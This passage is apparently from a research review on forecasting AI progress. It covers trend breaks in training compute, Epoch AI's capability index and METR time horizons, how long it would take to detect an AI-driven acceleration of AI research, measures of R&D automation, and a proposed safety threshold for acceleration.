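where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms, T is training compute and min picks the smaller of the two. Suppose A and T are equal and both double every year, so C quadruples. A forecaster who divides out the growth in compute will conclude that algorithms double capability every year. But if compute stops growing, capability stops too, however good the algorithms become. AI researchers who made a sudden leap in algorithms would gain nothing from it until the company had more chips.

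Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a less pessimistic explanation, that researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If growth stopped, they would have reason to look for algorithms that suit the chips they have. This resembles Lucas's argument, because the parameter depends on what researchers expect companies to do. A rate estimated during a compute boom could then be wrong for a period of fixed compute, but by less than the extreme case implies.

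This uncertainty affects forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues calculate when progress would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI could accelerate it without more people or chips. By their estimate, each one-point rise in ECI would have to raise research productivity by 15%. They put the recent gain at about 9% per point, based on a fourfold speedup reported by Anthropic's staff, but they think that speedup is very likely an overestimate. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year. The next table changes only that assumption.

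| Algorithmic progress a year | Implied return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

If the rate is 6, Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the threshold roughly equals the recent gain. If it is 10, another published estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the feedback would already be strong enough. Their conclusion that the feedback is still too weak therefore depends heavily on a rate that researchers have not estimated precisely.

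### The AI Futures Project's model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, combines parameters like these in a full forecast. The group had previously published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development. The model repeats the following steps.

1. People, AI agents and experiment compute produce better software, and each further improvement takes more effort.
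2. Better software and more training compute together raise effective compute, the model's general measure of progress.
3. Higher effective compute lets AI do more of the coding and improves its research taste, meaning its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments.
4. Both changes speed up the next round of software research.

The group says that only some of the parameter values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. It runs many simulations across the range of values it considers plausible. With the median parameters, better research taste alone couldn't sustain an acceleration after full automation, since each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of the simulations, successive doublings got faster.

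Changes to the model's structure have also shifted its forecasts considerably. With median parameters, the new model put the arrival of a superhuman coder about five years later than the group's previous model did. Only about one of those years came from new parameter estimates. Two came from a smaller effect of early automation, one from slower projected growth in compute and staff, and one from including experiment compute. The group hadn't noticed that its previous model omitted diminishing returns, in effect setting β to zero.

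An August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project added two ways to predict when AI will fully automate coding. The original method extrapolated METR's time horizon. One new method uses AI company revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. In a simplified version of the uplift method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to an uplift of 20. With these estimates, full automation is 21 months away. If uplift is only 1.2 today, the top of the range in a METR study, it is 33 months away.

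The group also began to simulate the leading company's training run, because software improvements take effect only after training. This slowed the predicted takeoff somewhat. But one forecaster assumed faster progress in research taste, based on evidence from a forthcoming evaluation.

The group also stopped calibrating the model on the assumption that progress today is what people would have achieved without AI, which it called "increasingly false". If AI already contributes to the measured rate, a model that attributes all of it to people and then adds the effect of AI counts that effect twice, which would make its predictions too early. Anyone who estimates parameters from recent data without separating human and AI contributions will have the same problem.

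Simpler models also rely on guesswork. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes its inputs as "basically educated guesses". One input is how much software must improve for AI to go from automating 50% of research tasks to 73%, for which the note gives a range of about 4.5 times to 67 times.

### How to test for invariance

The most direct test would be to vary labour and compute separately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and measuring their progress, though they note that this would be expensive. The experiment would cost less with AI labour in place of people. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

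Doubling one input may not be enough to estimate σ. In the earlier substitution table, doubling labour raises research effort by 47% if σ is 2.58 and by 33% if it is 0.5. A noisy experiment could easily miss that difference. With 100 times the labour, effort rises 35-fold if σ is 2.58 and twofold if it is 0.5. Companies can't hire 100 times as many researchers for an experiment, but they can run 100 times as many AI agents. They could repeat the experiment with each new model to see whether σ changes as AI improves.

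Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data are less reliable than most people realise and that experiments are the best way to improve them. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials. The evidence from 2026 so far mostly concerns what AI agents can do, rather than how their labour combines with compute. *Athanor* found agents useful where a computer could score the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended research without help. It adds that this may not settle whether AI is accelerating research, since acceleration might not require that ability.

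Forecasters can also check whether parameters stayed the same across the 2024 acceleration in capability scores, but this is difficult because companies have published little about the training compute of newer models. Of the three LLaMA generations that Ho and colleagues analyzed, only LLaMA 3.1 came out after the acceleration began, and its compute slope was well below those of the other two. The parameter may have changed, or that generation may be unusual, and four models from one generation are too few to tell which.

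Even a stable slope would be limited evidence that the parameter would hold if AI took over the research. If reasoning models caused most of the 2024 acceleration, as Ho and colleagues suspect, a stable slope would show only that the parameter held through a change in algorithms.

### Direction without a reliable size

Models of the research process can still be useful when their parameters are uncertain. If companies run short of chips, a trend line keeps its old slope, while a model that includes compute predicts slower progress. If AI takes over more research tasks, the model predicts a temporary or lasting acceleration. A forecaster can often trust the direction of these effects without knowing their size.

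A detailed model can seem to justify more confidence than its inputs do. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because the AI Futures Project's three methods gave similar dates for automated coding. But the methods share much of the same model, and the same people chose the parameters for all three. The group acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced those choices. Brendan Halstead, another of its forecasters, thought the model's forecast was overconfident and lowered its probability of automated coding by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

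Running more simulations won't correct the error if they all use the same wrong equation. Whitfill and Wu's result is a reason to publish separate forecasts for the case where labour can replace compute and the case where it can't. An average of the two might not describe either case, and readers couldn't tell how much it depended on that assumption.

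## Breaks already found in AI compute and capability data

Trends in AI have broken in both directions. Growth in the largest training runs slowed sharply soon after forecasters noticed how fast it was. Capability scores began to rise faster in 2024, and researchers still disagree about why.

### Training compute since 2012

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a total increase of more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced a sevenfold increase. The estimate was based on 15 systems.

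The trend stopped holding almost immediately. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, was the most compute-intensive model of 2017, and the language model GPT-3 was the most compute-intensive model of 2020. At OpenAI's rate, compute should have grown about 600-fold in the 31 months between them. GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, so extending the trend overestimates GPT-3's compute by a factor of about 400.

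A simple cost calculation would have given a warning. In July 2018, Carey (2018) was already considering, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, what would follow if experiments kept growing so fast. One rough estimate puts the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months while the price of computation halved every two years, a single training run would have cost more than a trillion dollars by late 2022.

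Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected a much larger sample of 123 milestone systems going back to 1952 and divided the history into three trends.

| Period | Models | Doubling time, months | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All | 21.3 | 17–29 |
| 2010–2022 | Regular scale | 5.7 | 4–9 |
| Late 2015–2022 | Large scale | 9.9 | 8–17 |

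The slope of the trend increased by a factor of about 3.7 around 2010. The change coincided with the arrival of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. The data don't show exactly when the break occurred, since the doubling time after it is almost the same whether the new era starts in 2010 or 2012.

The change in late 2015 was mainly a jump in level. Large companies began to spend far more on a few flagship models, whose training compute started 100 to 1,000 times above the existing trend, while other models continued at their old pace. This could explain OpenAI's figure. A single trend line fitted to small models from before the jump and large ones from after it is too steep, because it includes the jump in the growth rate. When Sevilla and colleagues combined both groups over roughly OpenAI's period, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months.

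They concede that the data also allow a simpler account, in which one trend slowed after 2017. They picked out the large models by eye first and chose a numerical cutoff afterwards. On either account, compute for the large models grew more slowly after 2017, doubling every 8.7 months instead of every 3.0. Possible reasons include a chip shortage, limited budgets, the difficulty of building large computing clusters, and companies keeping their biggest models secret. With so few large models, some of the slowdown may also be noise.

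More recent estimates are closer to these figures than to OpenAI's. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's measure, cites compute growth of three to four times a year, or a doubling every six to eight months. OpenAI's 2018 rate was more than elevenfold a year.

### Two lines through the ECI

The best-known evidence for a break in capabilities comes from Epoch AI's analysis of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI kept the 17 models that each had the highest ECI score when released. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a break date, and searched 5,000 possible dates for the best fit.

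The best-fitting date for the break was 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year after it, a slope ratio of 1.85. Epoch AI resampled the models and got 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Ho and colleagues had earlier found a ratio of 1.95 and a break in April 2024, using the index's original scale. Their work uses largely the same benchmark results, so it adds little independent support.

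The two-line fit has a BIC of 47.0, against 50.4 for a single line (lower is better), and it had the lower BIC in about 80% of the resampled data sets. The improvement is equivalent to an F statistic of about 10 in a break test, close to the 5% cutoff for a search over this many dates. So the evidence for some change is fairly good but not overwhelming.

The 17 scores also show that the old trend was uneven. The record rose by 22 points in the 15 months up to GPT-4 in March 2023, then by only 1.5 points in the 13 months up to GPT-4 Turbo. The rate of 8.3 points a year averages a very fast period and a near standstill. The early scores are also imprecise. GPT-3.5 scored 118.6, with an interval of 104 to 122.

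### METR's doubling times

METR's time horizons show a similar pattern. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original 170 tasks with a revised set of 228 and re-estimated its trends. The table gives the horizon's doubling time in days for different starting dates.

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| From 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

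METR could not retest the oldest models, so the first row of the last column combines old and new estimates. The trend is faster when the starting date is later, but each row includes all the models in the row below it, so the figures are not a before-and-after comparison. When Epoch AI looked for a break in METR's data, it found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, which was smaller and six months later than the one in the ECI.

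The estimates have been fairly steady since then. A chart by Dror Poleg that runs to April 2026 shows doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023, both taken from METR's results file.

### Eight curves on four measures

The first Epoch AI analysis compared its two lines only with a single line, so it didn't test for acceleration without a break. Epoch AI's broader comparison, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), covers the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code under tight restrictions.

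The eight candidate curves are a single straight line, a line with a break, a pair of lines (one for reasoning models and one for other models), several smooth accelerating curves, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

Flexible curves tend to fit past data better whether or not they are right, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured the prediction error over the following six months. It then added one more observation, refitted the curves, and repeated the process to the end of the series. Statisticians call this method expanding-window cross-validation.

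The pair of separate lines did best overall on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance, and their scores then rose roughly two to three times as fast as those of other models. Several of the accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the analysis can't determine a growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

The result did not depend on how Epoch AI prepared the data. In one version of the data, Epoch AI filled in daily values between record scores, because otherwise a company that releases more models can seem to progress faster.

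The predictions in this test were good, but a forecaster couldn't have made them this way in mid-2024. A forecaster needs a few reasoning models before fitting a line to them, and the first one, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out that September.

### A new method and a one-off jump

If reasoning models caused the acceleration, models without reasoning should have stayed near the old trend. A line fitted to the nine record scores up to the end of June 2024 rises by 8.3 points a year and, if extended, reaches about 137 in February 2025 and 138 in April 2025. Two models without reasoning came out in those months: GPT-4.5 scored 137.2 in February, and GPT-4.1 scored 137.4 in April. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came out two days after GPT-4.1 and scored 146.8.

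Later models fit the pattern less neatly. Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 145.3 without reasoning in September 2025. That is about four points above the old line, though the interval, 139.5 to 152.5, includes the line. Still, Ho and colleagues note that every model in their data that raised the record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

Epoch AI's interval for the break ends in August 2024, a few weeks before o1-preview was released, which is awkward for this explanation. One likely reason for the early date is that the two fitted lines had to meet. If scores jumped in late 2024, the second line would have to start climbing earlier to reach the new level. The lull after GPT-4 also pulls the estimated break towards early 2024.

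Allowing a jump also lowers the ratio of the slopes after and before the break from 1.85 to 1.6. Separate lines through the nine records before July 2024 and the eight after it have slopes of 8.3 and 13.5 points a year, with a jump of about five points in September 2024. Part of the faster growth in the two-line fit was therefore probably a single step up, just as part of the growth in OpenAI's compute trend was.

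A jump would raise a forecaster's trend line but leave its future slope much the same. *METR Time Horizons* predicts roughly this pattern, with progress slowing in 2026 or 2027 and time horizons returning to a doubling every seven months. It argues that companies made fast progress by scaling up reinforcement learning from a small share of their compute, and that they can't keep doing this for long. For example, if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the training budget and grows tenfold a year relative to it, it takes up the whole budget after two years.

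A comment below the post claims this had already begun. On the stricter measure of 80% success, the commenter sees little progress after GPT-4, then a rapid rise, then a return to the earlier slope after o3. The post's author did not see the same slowdown on the 50% measure and wanted more data. On the ECI, the record rose by about 12 points a year between o3 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. That is slower than the 15.5 of the two-line fit but faster than the old trend, though seven months is a short period to judge by.

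### Smooth curves and S-curves

Progress may also have accelerated gradually, without a break. A quadratic curve fitted to the same 17 ECI scores has a BIC of about 48.6, compared with 50.4 for the single line and 47.0 for the two lines. The two-line fit's advantage is too small to rule out the curve, which gives a very different forecast because it keeps getting steeper.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that progress may slow instead. New technologies often follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then reaching a plateau. The paper models a system's time horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. The second takes off as the first flattens, so the product can look like uninterrupted exponential growth. In the paper's fit, the base component grew fastest in November 2024, and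 the reasoning component was due to grow fastest in June 2026. Progress would then level off unless another breakthrough arrived.

They also fit one S-curve to METR's data, and its midpoint falls in June 2025. An S-curve levels off at twice its midpoint height, and METR's record models were then at roughly 100 minutes, so this curve can't rise much above 200. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes on the same set of tasks, though with a very wide interval. That model was released in November 2025 and was not among the 15 used in the fit. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, so the single S-curve has failed.

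The good fit that Ge and colleagues report for that curve was always weak evidence. They measured errors in minutes, so missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% counts about a thousand times as much as missing a 5-minute horizon by 10%. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives the two errors equal weight. Ge and colleagues also gave the single S-curve an advantage by choosing its parameters to minimise the same error measure they used to compare the models. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested all the curves on the data used to fit them, and they say they want to offer a plausible alternative, not a refutation.

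The version with two S-curves is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. Even after that, a plateau in the measured horizon could easily reflect a shortage of hard tasks. METR's revised set contains only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured how long people take on just five of them.

### The scaling objection

The scale researchers use to measure capability could also explain part of the acceleration. The ECI assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, and a different assumption could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. This would leave the order of the models unchanged, but it could add a bend to the trend or remove one.

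Changes in the mix of tests can have the same effect. Many benchmarks released since 2024 concentrate on mathematics, coding and problems with several steps, where reasoning models do especially well. Tests with several steps can also magnify small improvements. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a task that requires ten successful steps rises from 35% to 60%. If researchers move from short tests to long ones as models improve, steady progress can appear to accelerate.

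The same objection applies to METR's measure, because its task set combines 66 very short software tasks with longer ones from other collections. If both measures switched to harder tests at about the same time, their agreement on a break in 2024 would be weaker evidence than it seems.

METR's estimates depend on which tasks it uses. When METR revised its tasks, the doubling time for models from 2023 onwards fell from 165 to 131 days, which makes progress look about 26% faster, even though the two estimates cover mostly the same models. The revised tasks lowered the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

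WeirdML partially tests the scaling objection because it is a single benchmark rather than a changing collection. It showed no acceleration, as the objection predicts. But Epoch AI suggests this could also be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on in training. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

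The best test would be to run models from 2022 to 2026 on one fixed set of tasks that is neither too hard for the oldest nor too easy for the newest. Few benchmarks cover that range, which Epoch AI names as the main limit on its analysis. For now, the evidence for acceleration is strongest in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically, so companies can train models by trial and error. It is much less certain that AI progress as a whole sped up by the same factor.

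### Why AI research is an unlikely cause

None of these explanations needs AI systems to have sped up AI research, and several facts count against that cause in 2024.

The models of the time were too weak to have multiplied research output by 1.85. GPT-4 Turbo, released the day after the estimated break, had a 50% time horizon of about seven minutes, and Anthropic's staff did not start using coding agents until 2025. To get that increase purely by taking over tasks, AI would have had to do about 46% of the work instantly, and even more if extra research effort had diminishing returns or compute was scarce. Nobody has reported automation on that scale for early 2024.

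Better tools should help researchers improve all kinds of models, but GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 stayed on the old trend. Faster growth in compute doesn't explain the acceleration well either, since *METR Time Horizons* notes that compute costs didn't grow faster than before.

AI tools may have contributed somewhat to the research behind reasoning models, but their contribution need not have been large. People developed a much better training method, which is enough to explain most of the 2024 break. We can therefore learn little from that break about how large an AI-driven acceleration would be.

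### What a mid-2024 forecast would have missed

The ECI did not exist in mid-2024, so the ECI forecasts below are reconstructed from its scores for older models. They extend the line through the nine record scores up to the end of June 2024. The time horizon forecasts start from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 19 minutes in June 2024 and double every seven months, roughly the trend in METR's original data up to then. The last column shows how much earlier than forecast each actual value was reached.

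| Measure | Date | Forecast | Actual | Months early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | December 2024 | 135 | 142 | 10 |
| ECI | August 2025 | 140 | 150 | 14 |
| ECI | November 2025 | 143 | 154 | 16 |
| Time horizon | December 2024 | 34 minutes | 39 minutes | 2 |
| Time horizon | August 2025 | 72 minutes | 137 minutes | 7 |
| Time horizon | November 2025 | 102 minutes | 289 minutes | 11 |

After 17 months, the forecaster's predictions would have been 11 points too low on the ECI and too low by a factor of almost three on the time horizon. These errors are serious for anyone planning a year or two ahead, but smaller than the error from extrapolating the 2018 compute trend. At OpenAI's rate, a model with GPT-3's compute should have appeared two months after AlphaGo Zero, but it appeared 29 months later than predicted.

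A 95% band around the ECI forecast for November 2025 would have contained the outcome, but it would have been too wide to show whether progress would stall or double its pace. The early scores scatter so widely around the line that the band runs from about 129 to 156.

The choice of data mattered about as much as the break. A forecaster who distrusted the sparse scores from before 2023 would have fitted a line to only five records, from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most of that period was the lull after GPT-4, so the line rises by only 3 points a year. It gives 134 for November 2025, 20 points too low.

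## How soon an AI-driven acceleration could be confirmed

To confirm that AI had begun to speed up AI research, outside observers would have to wait for better models to come out, and then for enough of them to beat the old trend by more than chance would explain. Simulations and formulas for detection delay give estimates of the second wait. The first is harder to estimate because companies decide when to release their models.

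### Simulated accelerations

Ho and colleagues invented data in which they knew the right answer, then checked how soon benchmark scores would reveal it.

1. They generated models (600 in their example) spread over ten years. Capability rises along a straight line with random noise until a break date, such as the start of 2027, and then along a steeper line.
2. They created 30 benchmarks whose difficulty keeps rising at the old rate.
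3. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, and they kept only scores between 5% and 95%.
4. Using these scores alone, they estimated every model's capability, fitted two lines to the frontier models and estimated the break date. They declared an acceleration if the slope ratio exceeded a threshold.

With moderate noise, this rule detected a doubling of the slope within two to three months if all models accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it eightfold made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

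Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration made little difference to how soon it was detected, although a steeper line should diverge from the old trend sooner. One possible reason is that the simulated benchmarks don't get harder any faster, so rapidly improving models soon become too capable for them to measure. The rule also produces many false alarms. In simulations without an acceleration, it signaled one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed.

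An alarm from this rule is therefore weak evidence. Even if the rule caught every real acceleration, an alarm would be only about 2.6 times (1/0.38) as likely with an acceleration as without one. Someone who gave an acceleration a 10% chance beforehand should raise that to about 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the rule to flag cases for further investigation and say it shouldn't be treated as definitive. Epoch AI's summary for general readers includes the two-to-three-month figure but leaves out the false alarm rate.

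The rule can also miss real changes. Ho and colleagues' slope ratio of 1.95 for the 2024 break is just below their threshold of 2, so the rule would not have detected the break.

### The delay formula applied to the ECI

Ho and colleagues call their rule ad hoc and suggest borrowing from sequential testing. The earlier formula for values that scatter around a stable line gives a rough idea of what a better rule could achieve:

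T = (6hσ²/nδ²)^(1/3) years

Suppose the ECI rises by 15 points a year, scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation σ of 1.5 points, and companies release n = 8 frontier models a year. For odds of 100 to 1, h is 4.6. If the slope doubles, δ is 15 and T is 0.33 years, or about four months.

If releases are evenly spaced, a new frontier model comes out every six weeks. The first one after the break is on average 1.9 points above the old line, which gives odds of about 2 to 1 that the slope has doubled. The second is 3.8 points above it and raises the odds to 50 to 1. The third, four and a half months after the break, raises them to well over 100 to 1.

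The table gives the formula's delays in months for three amounts of scatter.

| Change in slope | Scatter 0.5 points | Scatter 1.5 points | Scatter 2.9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles at once | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Rises 1.5-fold at once | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Rises 1.25-fold at once | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Doubles gradually over a year | 6 | 9 | 12 |

The last row matters because AI has been taking over research work gradually. If the slope climbs steadily from 15 to 30 points a year, the first months provide almost no evidence of acceleration. With a scatter of 1.5 points, confirmation takes about nine months, by which time three quarters of the increase has happened.

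A scatter of 1.5 points is close to the noise in one of Ho and colleagues' examples, which was 0.05 units on a trend of 0.55 units a year. That is about a month of progress, or 1.4 points on the ECI. The scatter in real scores could be larger or smaller. The BIC of Epoch AI's two-line fit implies a scatter of about 2.9 points across all 17 record models, much of it from the uneven years before mid-2024. Four records from December 2024 to November 2025 (142, 147, 150 and 154) lie within half a point of a straight line. But records make progress look smoother than it is, because they leave out models that didn't beat the previous record.

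The assumed rate of eight models a year is slightly high, since only eight models set a record in the 17 months after June 2024. Because of the cube root, using the lower rate lengthens the delays by only about 13%.

The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows the trend before the acceleration exactly, but the current trend dates only from 2024. With two years of data, the correction applied earlier to productivity growth raises the delay from four months to five for a doubling in speed, and from ten months to 17 for a 1.25-fold speed-up.

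The lull after GPT-4 doesn't look like independent scatter around a line, so some shocks to the ECI may be permanent. That would make small changes in the pace of progress much harder to confirm. If lasting shocks move the ECI by about three points in a typical year, the formula for noisy growth rates still gives about four months to confirm a sudden doubling of the pace, but almost six years to confirm a 1.25-fold speed-up.

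### Delays before and after a release

These delays start when faster progress first shows up in public scores. Research speeds up earlier, because companies need time to build new methods into a model, train it, test it and release it. If this takes six months, a doubling in speed takes about ten months to confirm from the day research sped up, and a 1.25-fold speed-up takes about 16.

Companies also use models before they release them. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thinks Anthropic's staff probably had Claude Opus 4.6 in the last quarter of 2025, at least five weeks before its release on 5 February 2026. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company could delay a release to avoid crossing a safety threshold.

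A growing release delay can hide an acceleration, while a constant one only postpones the evidence. If the delay grows by three months over a year, the public sees only nine months of progress in that year. A real 1.25-fold speed-up would then look like a slight slowdown, with the slope falling from 15 points a year to 14.

The tests can also run out of hard problems. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic described in April 2026, at "at least" 16 hours. According to Anthropic, METR said this was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Above that level, a chart of time horizons could flatten even while progress was accelerating. Anterola and colleagues prefer the ECI because Epoch AI can keep adding harder benchmarks to it.

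Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. A model that suddenly scores well on one could therefore get too high an ECI at first, and an apparent acceleration might shrink as more results come in. Forecasters may have to wait for revisions, as with productivity data.

### Evidence about the cause

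Even a confirmed break in the ECI wouldn't show that AI caused it, as the 2024 break illustrates. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether scores on tests of AI research skills have also accelerated, and whether companies' spending on compute has jumped. If compute growth broke from its trend at about the same time, that could explain the faster progress.

Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Several could change before capability scores do. The table lists five of them, with a reason each might mislead.

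| Measure | Possible sign of automation | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks done by people, AI or both | AI does better alone | People's skills differ from one study to the next |
| Researchers' time, logged by software | People spend less time on tasks AI can do | Priorities may have changed |
| Division of compute between activities | More compute goes to running AI internally | Staff may use AI wastefully |
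| Compute as a share of research spending | The share rises | Larger training runs have the same effect |
| Number of researchers | The number falls | Companies may hire more people if AI makes each one more productive |

Chan and colleagues expect no single measure to track automation perfectly, so they recommend using several together. For example, if compute for internal AI use rises while researchers spend less time on coding, the extra compute is less likely to be waste. Companies may not want to publish some of these figures, so they recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with industry-wide totals.

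Staff surveys are easier to run but less reliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such survey questions.

In September 2026, Anthropic published one measure of this kind, its R&D Automation Index. It rates research tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages.

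The index could give an earlier warning than the ECI, because it measures the work rather than the models that eventually result from it. But it doesn't measure the pace of research. If the 26% were a share of working time and AI did all of it without human effort, researchers could produce at most 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as much from that change alone. Time spent supervising AI would reduce the gain, and AI's help with other tasks would add to it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so the index might rise further without a proportionate increase in the pace of research.

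### Kwa's inference from code volume

In July 2026, Kwa tried to work out researchers' productivity from the amount of code they produce. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa used a standard economic formula in which output depends on both code and other work. If coding took half of researchers' time before AI and the other work stayed the same, output rises by a factor of

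8^0.5 = 2.8

This result barely depends on how easily code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), researchers must have become about 23 times faster at coding and moved most of their time to other tasks, and output rises 2.75-fold. If code is a good substitute (an elasticity of 3), they need only have become 4.2 times faster, because they now spend nearly all their time coding, and output rises 3.1-fold.

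The estimate depends much more on the share of their time researchers used to spend coding. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median answer when he asked people, and he is very unsure of it. The gain is exactly twofold if the share was one third, and 4.3-fold if it was 70%.

More lines of code also don't always mean more useful code. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa took 1.83 as a rough central figure, which would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. In a version of his model where AI speeds up routine code more than important code, researchers' output then rises to between 1.8 and 2.1 times its previous level. He still thinks the gain is probably above twofold, and his central estimate is about 2.5.

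Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Nate Rush finds a twofold gain plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single measure. Rush estimates that useful code has risen only about 2.5-fold if AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value. Kwa's formula then gives a 1.6-fold gain. Some of the new code may also be for products rather than research.

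Both figures are gains in labour, but the speed of AI progress also depends on compute. Kwa cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the overall speed-up is roughly the gain in labour raised to the power 0.55. On that formula, a 2.8-fold gain in labour would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.8, and a 1.6-fold gain by about 1.3. Both are below the twofold speed-up that Anthropic said in April 2026 it was "well short of".

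If progress sped up by 1.8 times across all frontier models at once, confirming it would take about five months under the idealised formula. A speedup of 1.3 times would take about nine months to confirm. Data on code volume are available sooner and come directly from the research process, but converting them into a rate of progress requires several assumptions that outsiders can't check. Better data on how Anthropic's researchers divide their time, and on how much of the code they use, would settle much of the disagreement between Kwa and Rush.

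### A shared threshold for acceleration

Companies that promise extra safety measures if AI progress accelerates need a rule for deciding when it has. Anterola and colleagues propose one based on the commitments of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model crosses their threshold if it makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

The rule comes from two definitions. OpenAI's is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is two years of progress in one. Both amount to about twelve extra months of progress, since three months at five times the old pace add 12 months (4 × 3) and a year at twice the old pace also adds 12. Anterola and colleagues use OpenAI's version because only more advanced AI would trigger it, so all three companies should be able to accept it as a minimum.

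To apply the rule, an evaluator compares a company's newest frontier model with one released at least three months earlier. The evaluator divides the gain in score by the time between the releases, then compares that rate with a baseline from a fixed past period. The period has to be fixed because if the baseline kept rising along with progress, the comparison might never show a break.

Anterola and colleagues tried the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, using approximate scores from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Mythos scored 161, against 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. This is a gain of 43.6 points a year, 2.66 times the baseline of 16.4. Compared with Opus 4.6, released 61 days before Mythos, the rate was 3.29 times the baseline, so both rates were below five times the baseline.

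Noise alone would almost never trigger this rule. To cross the threshold, a model has to gain about 20 points in three months, compared with four on the baseline trend. If each score has a typical error of 1.5 points, the extra 16 points are nearly eight times the typical error in the difference between two scores. But the rule would also miss very large changes, such as progress becoming four times faster and staying that way for years. Ho and colleagues' rule, by contrast, detects a doubling but raises frequent false alarms.

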